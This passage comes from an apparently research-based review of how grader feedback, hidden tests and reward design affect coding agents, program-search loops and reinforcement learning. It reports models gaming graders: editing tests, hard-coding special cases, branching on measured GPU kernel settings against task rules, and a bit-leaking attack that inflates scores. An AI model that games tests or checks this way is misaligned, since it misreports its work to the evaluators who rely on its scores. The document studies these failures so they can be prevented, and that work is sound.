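In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions with feedback raised both the models' average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks, from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks, from 33% to 38%.

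Whether allowing several submissions adds more ordinary passes or more cheats depends on how many tests are wrong. If a share *s* of a benchmark's tasks has tests that contradict the description, several submissions add about 3(1 − *s*) points of ordinary passes and 5*s* points of cheats. The two are equal when *s* is 37.5%. Cuadron and Gupta cite an OpenAI audit that found defects in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified. If *s* were 16%, several submissions would add about 2.5 points of ordinary passes and 0.8 points of cheats.

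This probably overstates the harm, because not every defective test contradicts its description. But some of the gain came from cheating, since the researchers found edited tests and special cases among the passes on the original tasks. A designer may also consider one instance of cheating worse than one missed success.

The case for telling an agent that its work has failed is stronger on longer projects. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only about half of the 20-request chains described in the first section, where an undetected mistake becomes part of the code that later requests build on. The "verification failed" message raised chain completion for all ten agents, by 1 to 22 points.

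Both models repaired more of their faulty submissions when that message also named the failed tests. GPT-5.6's repair rate was 30.0% with the bare message and 46.4% with the test names, and Kimi K3's rates were 29.5% and 46.8%. Repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds brought GPT-5.6 to 53.9% and Kimi K3 to 58.7%, but the gains shrank quickly over the rounds.

Agents can also tolerate some wrong feedback, which matters to a designer who wants to add noise. GPT-6 Astra completed 49 of 100 chains without a supervisor and 64 with one that rejected only faulty work. It still completed 64 when the supervisor also rejected one correct submission in ten, and 53 when the supervisor rejected half of them. About 98% of the repair rounds that followed these false rejections left the code passing. At the highest rate of false rejections, these rounds used 31% of the agent's model calls.

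Deng and colleagues compared kinds of feedback on 30 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, including the hard ones from the previous section. Each problem had eight starting programs, which a model could revise up to eight times. In one group of runs, the model got no feedback and saw only the previous code. In a second group, it got the official judge's verdict and subtask scores. In the rest, it got reviews from Arbiter, the bug-finding model described earlier, which never sees the official tests.

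The table gives average scores out of 100, weighted by the number of problems at each difficulty. "Best of eight" is the highest official score among up to eight submitted revisions.

| Feedback | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one submission | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, best of eight | gpt-oss-120b, one submission | gpt-oss-120b, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs, before revision | 40.4 | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
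| None | 29.7 | 52.7 | 57.9 | 62.8 |
| Official verdict and subtask scores | 39.5 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 68.3 |
| Arbiter's verdict and bug-exposing input | 48.3 | 52.9 | 64.5 | 68.6 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 53.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 71.0 |

The one-submission columns compare different amounts of work. Without feedback, the single submission was the eighth revision. With the official judge, it was the first. With Arbiter, it was the first version Arbiter accepted, or the eighth revision if Arbiter accepted none.

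Revising without feedback made Qwen's programs worse. Its eighth revisions averaged 29.7 points, almost 11 below the starting programs, even though the researchers kept every starting program that already had a perfect score. The same procedure improved gpt-oss-120b's programs by nearly 12 points. A model that can't detect whether its last change helped may therefore do better if it stops early.

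Some of Qwen's revisions were good, though, since the best of the eight averaged 52.7. The model received no reply in either case, so the 23-point difference comes from using the official score to choose the version. Little of that difference can be luck, because the model wrote all eight revisions without learning anything from the tests.

The judge's verdict and subtask scores added 3.1 points for Qwen and 5.5 for gpt-oss-120b over the best of eight unaided revisions. Scores with Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis were another 2.9 and 2.7 points higher, respectively. As in the previous section's comparison, part of this advantage may come from extra computation, but the most useful feedback in this experiment contained no information from the official tests.

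An explanation of the fault also helped more than an input that exposes it. A verdict with a diagnosis worked better than a verdict with an input generator (a short program that prints a failing input) in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, difficulty and number of submissions. Adding the generator to the diagnosis did not consistently improve results. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the diagnoses and judged 83% of them correct. Of the 163 that correctly identified a bug, 54% also described how to fix it.

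If this holds for other graders, it is useful to designers, because a failing input is the part of a reply that lets an agent write a special case. But the comparison was biased towards the diagnosis, because every review included one, whereas Arbiter supplied a generator in only 51% of its reviews for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss-120b. The model also had to work out the input from the generator's code.

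### Access to the tests or detail in the reply

An agent needs access to files to edit tests, copy labels or read a supervisor's schedule. A designer can prevent all three by moving the files where the agent can't access them, without shortening the grader's replies.

Special cases are different, because an assertion message can contain everything an agent needs to write one. Suppose the date parser's grader wrongly expects "3 April 2024" to mean 4 April. If the test is hidden and the grader returns only "fail", the agent has little chance of guessing the expected date. If the grader returns a traceback that contains that date, the agent can hard-code it after one submission. Detailed feedback can therefore undo much of the protection of hiding the test files.

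Researchers have hardly tested the effect of this detail by itself. Zhong and colleagues compared allowing one submission with allowing several, but the agents could read the tests throughout. The rise in cheating from 33% to 38% may therefore have come from repeated failure rather than from the content of the feedback. Cuadron and Gupta varied the content by naming the failed tests, but they judged the repairs by those same tests.

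A cleaner experiment would keep the test files hidden, vary the feedback from one bit to a full traceback, and score the final programs on a second set of tests never used for feedback. Adding one-off contradictory tests would also help. An agent could hardly pass them unless the feedback had revealed the wrong value, so the pass rate would measure how often agents exploit a leak.

### Full detail on public tests, pass or fail on hidden ones

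A common compromise is to give the agent full access to the public tests but almost no information about the hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues do this in SWE-AGI. The agent gets the written standards for the software it must build, a fixed interface, and the public tests, which are a tenth of the total. It can run these as often as it likes, read every error message and write further tests of its own. After each submission, it learns only pass or fail for the hidden tests.

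This gives the agent detailed feedback on the public tests, where a leak does little harm because writing a special case for a public test earns no credit on the hidden tests. The pass/fail replies add little overfitting, according to the earlier calculation for an agent that stops the first time it passes randomly drawn tests.

Under these conditions, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15 in the February 2026 results. Kimi K2.5 attempted only the six easy tasks and completed two, though it passed 92% of the six tasks' tests combined. An agent that passes most but not all of a task's tests keeps getting the reply "fail" and has to find the remaining faults from the standards and its own tests.

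A small set of public tests often misses such faults. Suppose the date parser has 22 public tests in addition to its 200 hidden ones, all drawn at random, and one fault that affects 1% of dates. The public tests all miss the fault with probability 0.99²², or 80%, while at least one hidden test catches it with probability 87%. In 69% of cases, the agent passes every public test but fails at least one hidden test, with nothing to indicate the cause. For a fault that affects 5% of dates, the figure falls to 32%.

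A designer can reduce this problem without revealing more about the hidden tests by choosing public tests that cover each kind of input at least once. The date parser would need at least one public test with a slash date, one with a two-digit year and one with a misspelt month. The agent could then find a fault that breaks a whole category, and the hidden tests would still check other values and combinations. Public tests chosen this way are no longer a random sample, so the agent can't use its public score to estimate its hidden score.

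Zhang and colleagues tested only this arrangement, so their results don't show how the agents would have done with more or less feedback. They also report a single pass rate for public and hidden tests together, so it is unclear whether the agents did better on the tests they could read.

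## Feedback in program search and self-improving agents

A program search loop automates submitting a program, reading the reply and trying again. A language model proposes a program, the grader scores it, and the loop keeps it if it beats the previous best. The model then sees the best program so far, usually with its score, and proposes a change. In a loop for the date parser, the model might add a rule for misspelt months, and the loop would keep the new version if it passed more of the 200 hidden inputs. Simple loops keep one program, while evolutionary loops keep an archive and choose which program the model should change next.

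Such loops can make many queries without anyone watching. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, and a typical run produced about 100 programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) puts the number of language model calls in a run at tens of thousands, though not every call yields a program for the grader to score.

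The hidden tests influence the model even if it never sees a score, because the scores determine which program it changes next. A loop that makes 1,000 keep-or-discard decisions can leak up to 1,000 bits about the tests. With 200 hidden tests, the transcript bound then allows an error of more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

The damage in practice is smaller but visible. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs from runs on ten programming-contest problems, using the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of runs and problems, so the rates for individual systems are rough.

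### Letting the search read the scorer

Several search systems let the model read the grader's source code, which may contain the test cases. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a signal-processing task by running three systems with and without access to the source, three times each. Without access, the search received only a validity verdict, a score and some summary metrics.

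Access to the source raised the average score by 0.093 on the original test signals, where scores ranged from about 0.66 to 0.80. The advantage fell to 0.052 on new signals of the same kinds and to 0.009 on signals with new shapes and new noise. Some of the benefit was probably real, since the source also shows how the grader computes the score, and one of the three systems kept an advantage of 0.066 even on the signals with new shapes and noise. The other two scored slightly lower on those signals with access than without it.

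Access changed the score by less than 1% on a task to find the best packing of 26 circles. The task has only one test case and the only aim is to solve it, so there are no other cases to generalize to.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends broad test sets that cover edge cases, so that a program can't score well by hard-coding behaviour for a narrow workload. It also recommends restricting which parts of the code the model may change. In one of its examples, a program that was supposed to balance work across the parts of a large model, called experts, achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of them a weight of zero.

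### GPU kernels that favour the measured settings

A program can also overfit by being fast only on the settings that the grader measures. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied this with GPU kernels, short programs that run on a graphics processor, using 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks on an Apple chip. Each kernel reads settings such as the grid size or the modulus for its arithmetic when it runs. The grader averaged the kernel's speed over three settings per task, but gave a score of zero if any output was wrong. Gallego held out one more setting and measured it only after the search.

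Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the kernels in a loop of 10 to 15 rounds that kept one program at a time. After each round, the model saw the name of each measured setting, whether the output was correct, and how fast the kernel ran in that setting. The prompts contained no instruction to exploit the grader.

In 53 of the 65 completed runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the measured settings. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the final kernel either gave wrong output on the unseen setting or failed to beat the starting kernel by 5% there.

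The clearest case comes from a cryptographic task that multiplies *d* tables of numbers. Simplified, the kernel by Opus 4.7 looks like this:

```
if (d == 2) {
    // hand-tuned: three multiplications, no loop
} else {
    // general loop for every other d
}
```

The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel in the measured settings, which all had *d* = 2, but 0.90 times as fast in the unseen setting, which had *d* = 3. The model described *d* = 2 as "the benchmark case" in its note. The task description prohibited hard-coding such values in the kernel. The code satisfied this rule by reading *d* at run time, but then branched on its value.

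The task asked for a kernel that handles any *d*, but the 8.14 speed-up applies only to *d* = 2. Programmers often write a fast path for a common case, and somebody who only needs *d* = 2 would get the full speed-up. The *d* = 2 branch may not explain the whole shortfall, because the unseen setting also used a different number system. When Gallego repeated the run, the new kernel had no such branch. It was still 5.3 times as fast on the measured settings and 0.89 times as fast on the unseen one, because the model had tuned multiplication only for the number system that the grader measured.

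An audit sorted the 16 failures by cause:

- Nine kernels were tuned to the identity of the measured settings, as in this example.
- Two gave wrong answers in code that no measured setting had ever run. One of them was 36.5 times as fast on the measured settings, but a constant in its other branch was slightly off.
- Three relied on statistical features of the measured data. One was 6.87 times as fast when its inputs were evenly spread, but only 1.02 times as fast when a few values dominated.
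- Two had not overfitted. The starting kernel had already reached the hardware's limit on the unseen setting, which left no room for improvement.

This leaves 14 of the 53 wins, or 26%, with some form of overfitting. The split between causes is less certain, because a language model did the grading and a second model, which wasn't shown those grades, matched them in 15 of the 21 cases it checked.

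Looking for suspicious branches would catch many of these kernels, but not all. In another cryptographic task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine and made the kernel 2.10 times as fast on the measured settings. The unseen setting used the routine 15 times per thread instead of three, which overflowed the processor's registers and slowed the kernel to 0.34 times its starting speed. The code didn't test for a setting and its output was correct, so neither a search for branches nor correctness tests would have caught the slowdown. Gallego therefore advises designers to measure speed as well as correctness on the holdout.

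Gallego gave every model the same detailed feedback, so his results can't show whether shorter feedback would have produced fewer of these kernels. Removing the speeds but keeping the names of the settings might not have helped much, because a model can infer from the names alone what to optimize for.

### Removing a leaked setting

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions included the unseen setting by mistake. One gave the modulus as "3329 or 8380417", though the grader measured only 3329, and GPT-5.5 wrote a separate fast path for each modulus. Across the three tasks, four winning kernels contained code written for the unseen setting. They passed the holdout check, so the 30% failure rate doesn't include them.

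Gallego then reran all three models on these tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with the unseen setting removed from them. With the original descriptions, four of the nine kernels had a branch for the unseen setting. All four branches disappeared when the setting was removed from the descriptions. On the modulus task, GPT-5.5's kernel fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the starting speed on the unseen setting.

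But the number of kernels that passed the holdout check hardly changed, with seven of nine passing with the leak and eight of nine without it. On the same modulus task, the other two models failed with the leak and passed without it. Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain changes in either direction, including GPT-5.5's drop. The experiment is good evidence that the leak caused the branches, but weak evidence about how much the branches affected performance.

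Hiding a setting also doesn't help if a model can guess it. Without the leak, GPT-5.5 still wrote a branch for 32-byte digests, a standard size in cryptography. In that case it tuned every size equally well, and the gain carried over. Gallego suggests choosing holdout values that nobody would guess. Two kernels with fast paths for the measured grid sizes, all powers of two, failed the holdout check because the unseen sizes included 192 and 1,536.

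### A limit on overfitting and an attack that nearly reaches it

Gallego proves two results about such loops and checked them in Lean. The first adapts the transcript bound. Suppose the grader measures each program on *N* settings, drawn independently from a population, and its replies carry at most *k* bits over the whole run. Let *B* be the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. Then, with probability at least 1 − *β*, no submitted program's measured score exceeds its population score by more than

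*r* = *B* √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / (2*N*) ).

The proof counts transcripts as before. The replies can lead the loop to at most 2^(*k*+1) different programs, including the starting program.

For large *k*, the error radius grows in proportion to the square root of *k*/*N*, where *k* is the number of leaked bits and *N* is the number of settings. Quadrupling the leaked bits therefore doubles the radius, and quadrupling the settings as well returns it to its original size.

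The second result is an attack that needs only one-bit comparisons between programs. It works when a program can recognize which group a test case belongs to. The date parser can illustrate it, if the grader holds 48 dates and all 12 months are equally common among users' dates:

1. The agent pairs the months: January with February, March with April, and so on.
2. For each pair, it compares two parsers that are identical except that one handles only the first month of the pair and the other only the second. The grader replies with the better one, which shows which month is more common in the hidden tests.
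3. After six comparisons, the agent submits a parser that handles the more common month of each pair and fails on the other.

This parser gets half of all new dates right, regardless of the grader's replies. It does better on the 48 hidden dates because it handles the months that happen to be overrepresented there. In Gallego's simulation of an attack this size, the measured score was about 14 percentage points too high, while his theorem guarantees an overestimate of about 3 points.

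In general, suppose there are *m* equally likely groups, and a program can raise or lower its score on each group by *σ*. If *m* is at most *N*/4, the attack uses *m*/2 bits and inflates the expected score by at least (*σ*/8)√(*m*/*N*). The upper limit has the same square-root growth, so it can't be tightened by more than a constant factor. Reducing the reply to one bit slows this kind of overfitting but doesn't stop it.

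The kernels automatically meet the theorem's main condition because the grader passes each one its settings. A kernel can therefore recognize a test case with just an `if` statement.

Gallego also proves that the attack weakens when settings are hard to guess. If no single value has a probability above *μ*, and a program has special branches for at most *L* values, the expected inflation is at most 2*σL*√(*μ*/*N*). Cryptographic standards use only a few moduli, so a few branches can cover them all. But if a grid size is drawn from 100,000 possibilities, any value a model names will probably never come up. The bound covers only programs that name particular values. A branch such as "size above 1,000" can split a large range into two equal groups, and the attack works again.

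### Ten rounds with three settings

Gallego applies his upper limit, at 95% confidence, to a ten-round search. If the grader returns only whether the new program won, the run leaks 10 bits, one per round. His grader returned three speeds per round, each stored as a 64-bit number, for a total of 64 × 3 × 10 = 1,920 bits.

| Reply in each of ten rounds | Bits leaked | Error limit with three settings | Settings needed for an error of 10% of the range |
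|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 78% of the range | 184 |
| Better or not | 10 | 133% | about 530 |
| Three speeds, rounded to whole percentages | 200 | 487% | about 7,100 |
| Three speeds at full precision | 1,920 | 1,490% | about 67,000 |

The second and fourth rows are from Gallego, and the others were calculated with the same formula. If the error limit is above 100% of the range, the measured score gives no guarantee about the population score.

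The models could learn much less than the 1,920 bits, since most digits of a measured speed are noise or predictable. A more basic problem, shown in the first row, is that with three settings even a grader that never replied couldn't certify a useful result. Shorter replies start to help only once the grader has hundreds of settings.

The three settings were also a fixed list rather than random draws, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A fixed list makes overfitting easier, because a program can be tuned to all three settings exactly. For suites this small, Gallego treats the holdout as the only trustworthy measurement.

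### REUSE returns only the promotion decision

A self-improving agent uses the same kind of loop to change itself. It proposes a new version of its prompt, tools or code, runs that version on a benchmark and adopts it if the score rises. Adopting a version is called a promotion. A false promotion, one that doesn't improve the population score, can mislead the search because later changes build on it.

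*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a rule for deciding which candidates to promote using one fixed set of evaluation tasks. In each round, the agent proposes up to *K* candidates. The grader compares each with the current version and returns only which candidate it promoted, if any. The agent receives no scores or results for individual tasks.

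The comparison is a paired sign test. Let *n*₊ be the number of tasks that the candidate solves and the current version fails, *n*₋ the number where the reverse happens, and *M* their sum. Tasks with the same result for both are ignored. If the candidate were no better, each disagreement would favor it with a probability of at most one half. The test therefore computes the chance of at least *n*₊ heads in *M* tosses of a fair coin and promotes the candidate only if that chance is small enough.

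How small it has to be depends on the history of the run. Suppose the search has reached round *t* after *p* promotions. Those promotions could have fallen in any *p* of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have picked any of *K* candidates. This gives C(*t* − 1, *p*) *K*^*p* possible histories, each of which leads to *K* new candidates. REUSE sets aside a total error budget *α*, such as 5%, and gives each possible comparison the share

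*δ* = *α* *w*_*t* *v*_*p* / ( C(*t* − 1, *p*) *K*^(*p*+1) ),

where *w*_*t* = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) and *v*_*p* = 1/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)). Each set of weights adds up to at most 1, so the shares for all rounds, histories and candidates add up to at most *α*. With probability at least 1 − *α*, every promotion in the entire run is therefore a real improvement. Half of each share goes to the sign test. The other half pays for a lower bound on the size of the improvement, which the grader keeps for the evaluator.

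The guarantee holds only if the tasks are drawn independently and the agent learns about them solely through the promotion decisions. It differs from the guarantee given by the one-bit rule of Bertran and colleagues, which only limits how wrong the measured score can be.

If the date parser search tests one candidate per round with a budget of 5%, *δ* is 0.0125 in the first round, so the sign test must give a p-value of at most 0.00625. A new version that breaks nothing has to fix at least eight of the 200 inputs, or 4 percentage points. A version that fixes 20 inputs and breaks eight would fail despite its net gain of 6 points, because 28 fair coin tosses give at least 20 heads 1.8% of the time, which is above the 0.625% limit.

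By round 20, after two promotions, the test for promotion is much stricter. There are 171 possible histories, and *δ* has fallen to about 0.00000006. A version that breaks nothing has to fix 26 inputs, a gain of 13 percentage points. A parser that already passes 90% of the tests has only 20 left to fix, so REUSE could never promote another version. With 2,000 tests, 26 fixes would be a gain of only 1.3 points.

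Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, a hostile agent can force a false promotion if the threshold grows too slowly with the number of rounds and promotions.

### Results on one tabular dataset

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task in which a classifier predicts the type of forest on a piece of land from 54 measurements. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's settings. The researchers ran each method 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000, and measured true gains on a holdout of 50,000 examples.

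They compared REUSE with seven other rules, all of which showed the model its evaluation scores. "Best of *K*" promotes the candidate with the largest positive gain. Four others do the same but use different methods to choose which earlier version the model sees or edits. These four imitate the self-improving agents SICA and DGM and the program-search system AlphaEvolve. The PACE-style rule applies a significance test at the 5% level to every candidate. The Bonferroni-style rule divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible candidates in a run.

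| Rule | Promotions per run (2,000 examples) | False promotions in 30 runs (2,000) | True gain in points (2,000) | False promotions in 30 runs (10,000) | True gain in points (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of *K* | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| SICA-style | 12.3 | 72 | 6.36 | 62 | 6.56 |
| DGM-style | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 | 18 | 4.03 |
| Elite (AlphaEvolve-style) | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
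| Niche-elite (AlphaEvolve-style) | 12.3 | 71 | 6.46 | 44 | 6.37 |
| PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 examples, about one in five promotions under best of *K* was false. REUSE made no false promotions and ended with almost the same true gain.

The comparison doesn't show that withholding the scores prevented false promotions. The Bonferroni-style rule returned scores and also made no false promotions, and the PACE-style rule made only four. Most false promotions under best of *K* probably came from accepting tiny gains that were noise, which any reasonable significance test would reject.

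Unlike the other rules, REUSE first compared candidates on 20,000 development examples and submitted only those that looked clearly better there. In ten further runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, it tested a candidate on the evaluation set only about four times per run, so its threshold could tighten only a little. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested one candidate in every round. That version also made no false promotions, but promoted only one candidate per run on average, compared with 3.2 for the main version. The high true gain therefore seems to depend heavily on the development data.

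The false promotions did little lasting harm here, since best of *K* matched REUSE's final gain. REUSE's clearer advantage is that an evaluator can trust the reported progress without a fresh holdout. A lower bound computed from the reused set alone held in all 60 runs. With 2,000 examples, it certified an average gain of 3.1 points, when the true gain was 7.0. With 10,000, it certified 5.3 points, when the true gain was 7.2.

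This was one tabular task with a small model, and Sun and colleagues leave coding agents to future work. Their model could only choose values from a fixed set, such as a learning rate or a tree depth, so it couldn't write a branch that recognizes a test case, as the kernel-writing models did. The guarantee would still cover such a branch if the tests were independent draws, because the proof doesn't restrict the candidates.

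A kernel search with three settings couldn't use the sign test, because even three wins out of three would happen by chance one time in eight. A designer would first need a way to generate many settings at random. The model could then get detailed feedback on a few development settings, as Qwen did on its development examples, while promotion would depend on a much larger hidden set.

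## Reward in reinforcement learning as grader feedback

Reinforcement learning changes the agent's language model, which stayed fixed in the earlier settings while only its programs changed. The model writes a program, a grader runs the hidden tests on it, and the training software turns the result into a number called the reward. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that highly rewarded programs become more likely. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, ends in a reward and is therefore a query to the grader. Feedback from earlier rollouts affects later ones through the adjusted weights.

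### From test results to a weight update

In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes a group of programs for each problem, often eight or 16. If program *i* gets reward *r*ᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*)/*σ*.

The update raises the probability of every token in a program with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one.

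Suppose the date parser is one of the training problems, and a program earns 1 if it passes all 200 hidden inputs and 0 otherwise. If four of 16 programs pass, each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing program has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

Training usually goes over the same problems several times. With 16 rollouts per problem, ten passes give 160 replies about the same 200 inputs. Real runs are similar in size. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems per step, over 768 steps and 3,521 problems, or about 14 passes and 223 replies per problem.

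### Why stopping at the first pass doesn't help

An agent that makes up to 160 submissions and stops at its first pass can reach only 160 programs. By the earlier formula, a program that passes all 200 inputs then has a failure rate below 4%, with 95% confidence. In training, a pass doesn't end the run. It changes the weights, and so does a fail in the same group, so the next programs depend on exactly which rollouts passed. With 2¹⁶⁰ possible histories, the limit rises to 57%, or 43% if solved exactly. (Replies about other problems don't count here, as long as their tests are independent of these.)

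A trainer could drop each problem after its first pass, but then only the group with that pass would teach the model anything.

### Why the weights store much less than 160 bits

The 160 bits are an upper limit, and the weights store less than that about any one test for several reasons. Many replies are predictable: if the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a pass/fail reply carries only 0.14 bits on average. The reply also doesn't identify the failed test or the faulty line, so the update raises or lowers the probability of all the program's tokens together. In the run by Li, Liu and colleagues, each update also averaged over 1,024 programs.

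The model also has to write a special case before a reward can reinforce it. If it would write the right special case for one hidden date in 1 out of 1,000 rollouts, the chance of that special case appearing at least once in 160 rollouts is 15%.

Shared weights add some protection, because an update for one problem also affects the model's answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the grader accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, the wrong answer made up about 13% of the accepted answers.

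When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%, because the answer was rejected on the other 63 problems and each rejection lowered its probability. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the final share averaged 16% but varied widely between runs, and it rose by 60 percentage points at a higher learning rate. Giving every problem its own copy of the model removed the link between how widely a wrong answer was accepted and how much it spread.

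Even in this small setting, the protection failed at the two highest learning rates, where training amplified wrong answers that only one problem accepted. A special case for "03/04/24" resembles such an answer because it earns no reward on other programming problems. Returning a default value whenever the code crashes may earn some reward on many of them, so shared weights could spread that habit.

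This also makes a habit of writing special cases a more important kind of overfitting than memorizing a date. Developers train a model to use it on new problems, where the habit could do harm but the memorized date is useless.

### All-or-nothing, partial and weighted rewards

Under all-or-nothing reward, a model may learn nothing from a hard problem for a long time. The obvious remedy is to reward the fraction of tests passed. Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two rewards on programming-contest problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one program and with the best of 16. RLOO is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

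| Model and method | One program, all-or-nothing | One program, fraction passed | Best of 16, all-or-nothing | Best of 16, fraction passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

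With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, partial credit sped up early learning but didn't clearly improve the final result in any setting. When only the best of 16 programs counted, its results were slightly worse every time. Giving harder tests more weight did no better overall, and neither did switching from partial to all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training.

This seems to happen because a program's pass rate is a poor guide to how close it is to being correct. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program with a better approach and a small mistake failed them all, so partial credit reinforced the brute-force program. Li, Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the failed programs for 392 problems into those a small fix could repair and those that needed a different approach, such as programs fitted to the tests. Both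 kinds appeared for 318 problems, and for 116 of these, a program that needed a different approach had the highest pass rate.

Partial credit can also reward special cases directly. Suppose 15 of 16 date parsers pass 180 of 200 inputs, and the last passes 181 because of a lucky special case. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is tiny here, so the special case gets an advantage of 3.9. A program that passed all 200 inputs would get the same 3.9 if the other 15 still passed 180. Under RLOO, the special case would get 0.005 and the perfect program 0.1. Real groups vary more, which shrinks the effect. All-or-nothing reward gives nothing for the 181st input, but it gives full reward for a special case that fixes the last failing one.

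Rewarding a model for something easier than passing a test can encourage another shortcut. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a reward of 0.2 for code that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. The models often learned to ignore the problem and print a fixed string such as "0", and they solved fewer problems outright than a comparison model.

Weighting rewards is meant to correct for differences in how many tests cover each behaviour. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a suite may cover one function with a single hard test and another with 100 trivial ones, many of which passed before the agent changed anything. Their method groups tests that reject the same patches, and groups patches that pass the same tests. It then gives more weight to test groups that few patch groups pass, and updates the weights as the model improves. They report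 denser and more stable learning signals. However, a faulty test that only a special case can pass may also get a high weight, because almost nothing passes it.

### Text the model reads and reward it doesn't

A rollout may include several attempts, with test results in between. The model receives those results as text and can use them in its next attempt. The reward is not shown to the model and affects it only through updates to its weights.

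*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used different tests for the feedback the model read and the reward it received. The model had up to three attempts at each programming-contest problem. After a failed attempt, it read error messages and results from the public tests. Once it passed these or ran out of attempts, the training software ran the private tests too and gave a reward of 1 if everything passed and −1 if anything failed. It also gave a penalty of 0.2 for an attempt without valid code.

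With up to three attempts per problem, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved 27.5% of the test problems before training and 40.1% after. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 10.5% to 16.0%. The trained models used the feedback text, because they repaired far fewer errors when the researchers replaced it with feedback on an unrelated program.

Gehring and colleagues split the tests partly so that the model couldn't earn the reward just by copying an expected output from a message. The experiment had no version without the split, so it doesn't show how often such copying would have happened.

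### Training on error messages

More recent methods use the message itself to change the weights. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call theirs SDPO:

1. The model writes a program, and the grader returns an error message.
2. The software shows the model the problem again, this time with the message, and computes how likely it would now find each token of the program it has already written. This version with extra information is the "self-teacher".
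3. The software adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions without the message move towards the self-teacher's.

The advantage of a token *y* is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the message to its probability without it. If the message mentions a division by zero, the tokens that caused it become less likely, while the probabilities of the other tokens may hardly change. Basic GRPO would penalize every token equally. When another rollout in the group has solved the problem, the self-teacher also sees that solution.

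Training Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems with SDPO raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO with pass/fail reward reached 41.2%. SDPO needed a quarter as many rollouts to match GRPO's final accuracy. SDPO helped larger models more, and did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The messages account for only part of this gain. In a separate comparison at a slightly earlier point in training, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Messages alone therefore did no better than pass/fail reward. On science and tool-use tasks where the grader returned no messages, SDPO still scored higher than GRPO (70.2% versus 66.6%).

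The 48.8% accuracy is also limited evidence about new tests, because the training tests were a random half of the validation tests, on the same 131 problems. By step 80, each problem had received about 156 replies, and messages about wrong answers included the test's input and expected output. Adding a special case for a training test wouldn't fix a failure in the other half, so memorizing alone can't easily explain the gain. But the 48.8% doesn't measure how well the model would do on new programming problems.

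A model trained on such messages no longer has to find a special case by chance first. If the message says that "1 May 68" should give 1968-05-01, the self-teacher may favour a rule for choosing the century or tokens that lead to that one answer. Training puts either preference into the weights, so the model can later act on it without seeing the message. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, distinguishes cases by whether the model could work out the extra information from what it sees in use. It may be able to work out a century rule if the task description implies one, but it can't work out the intended reading of "03/04/24".

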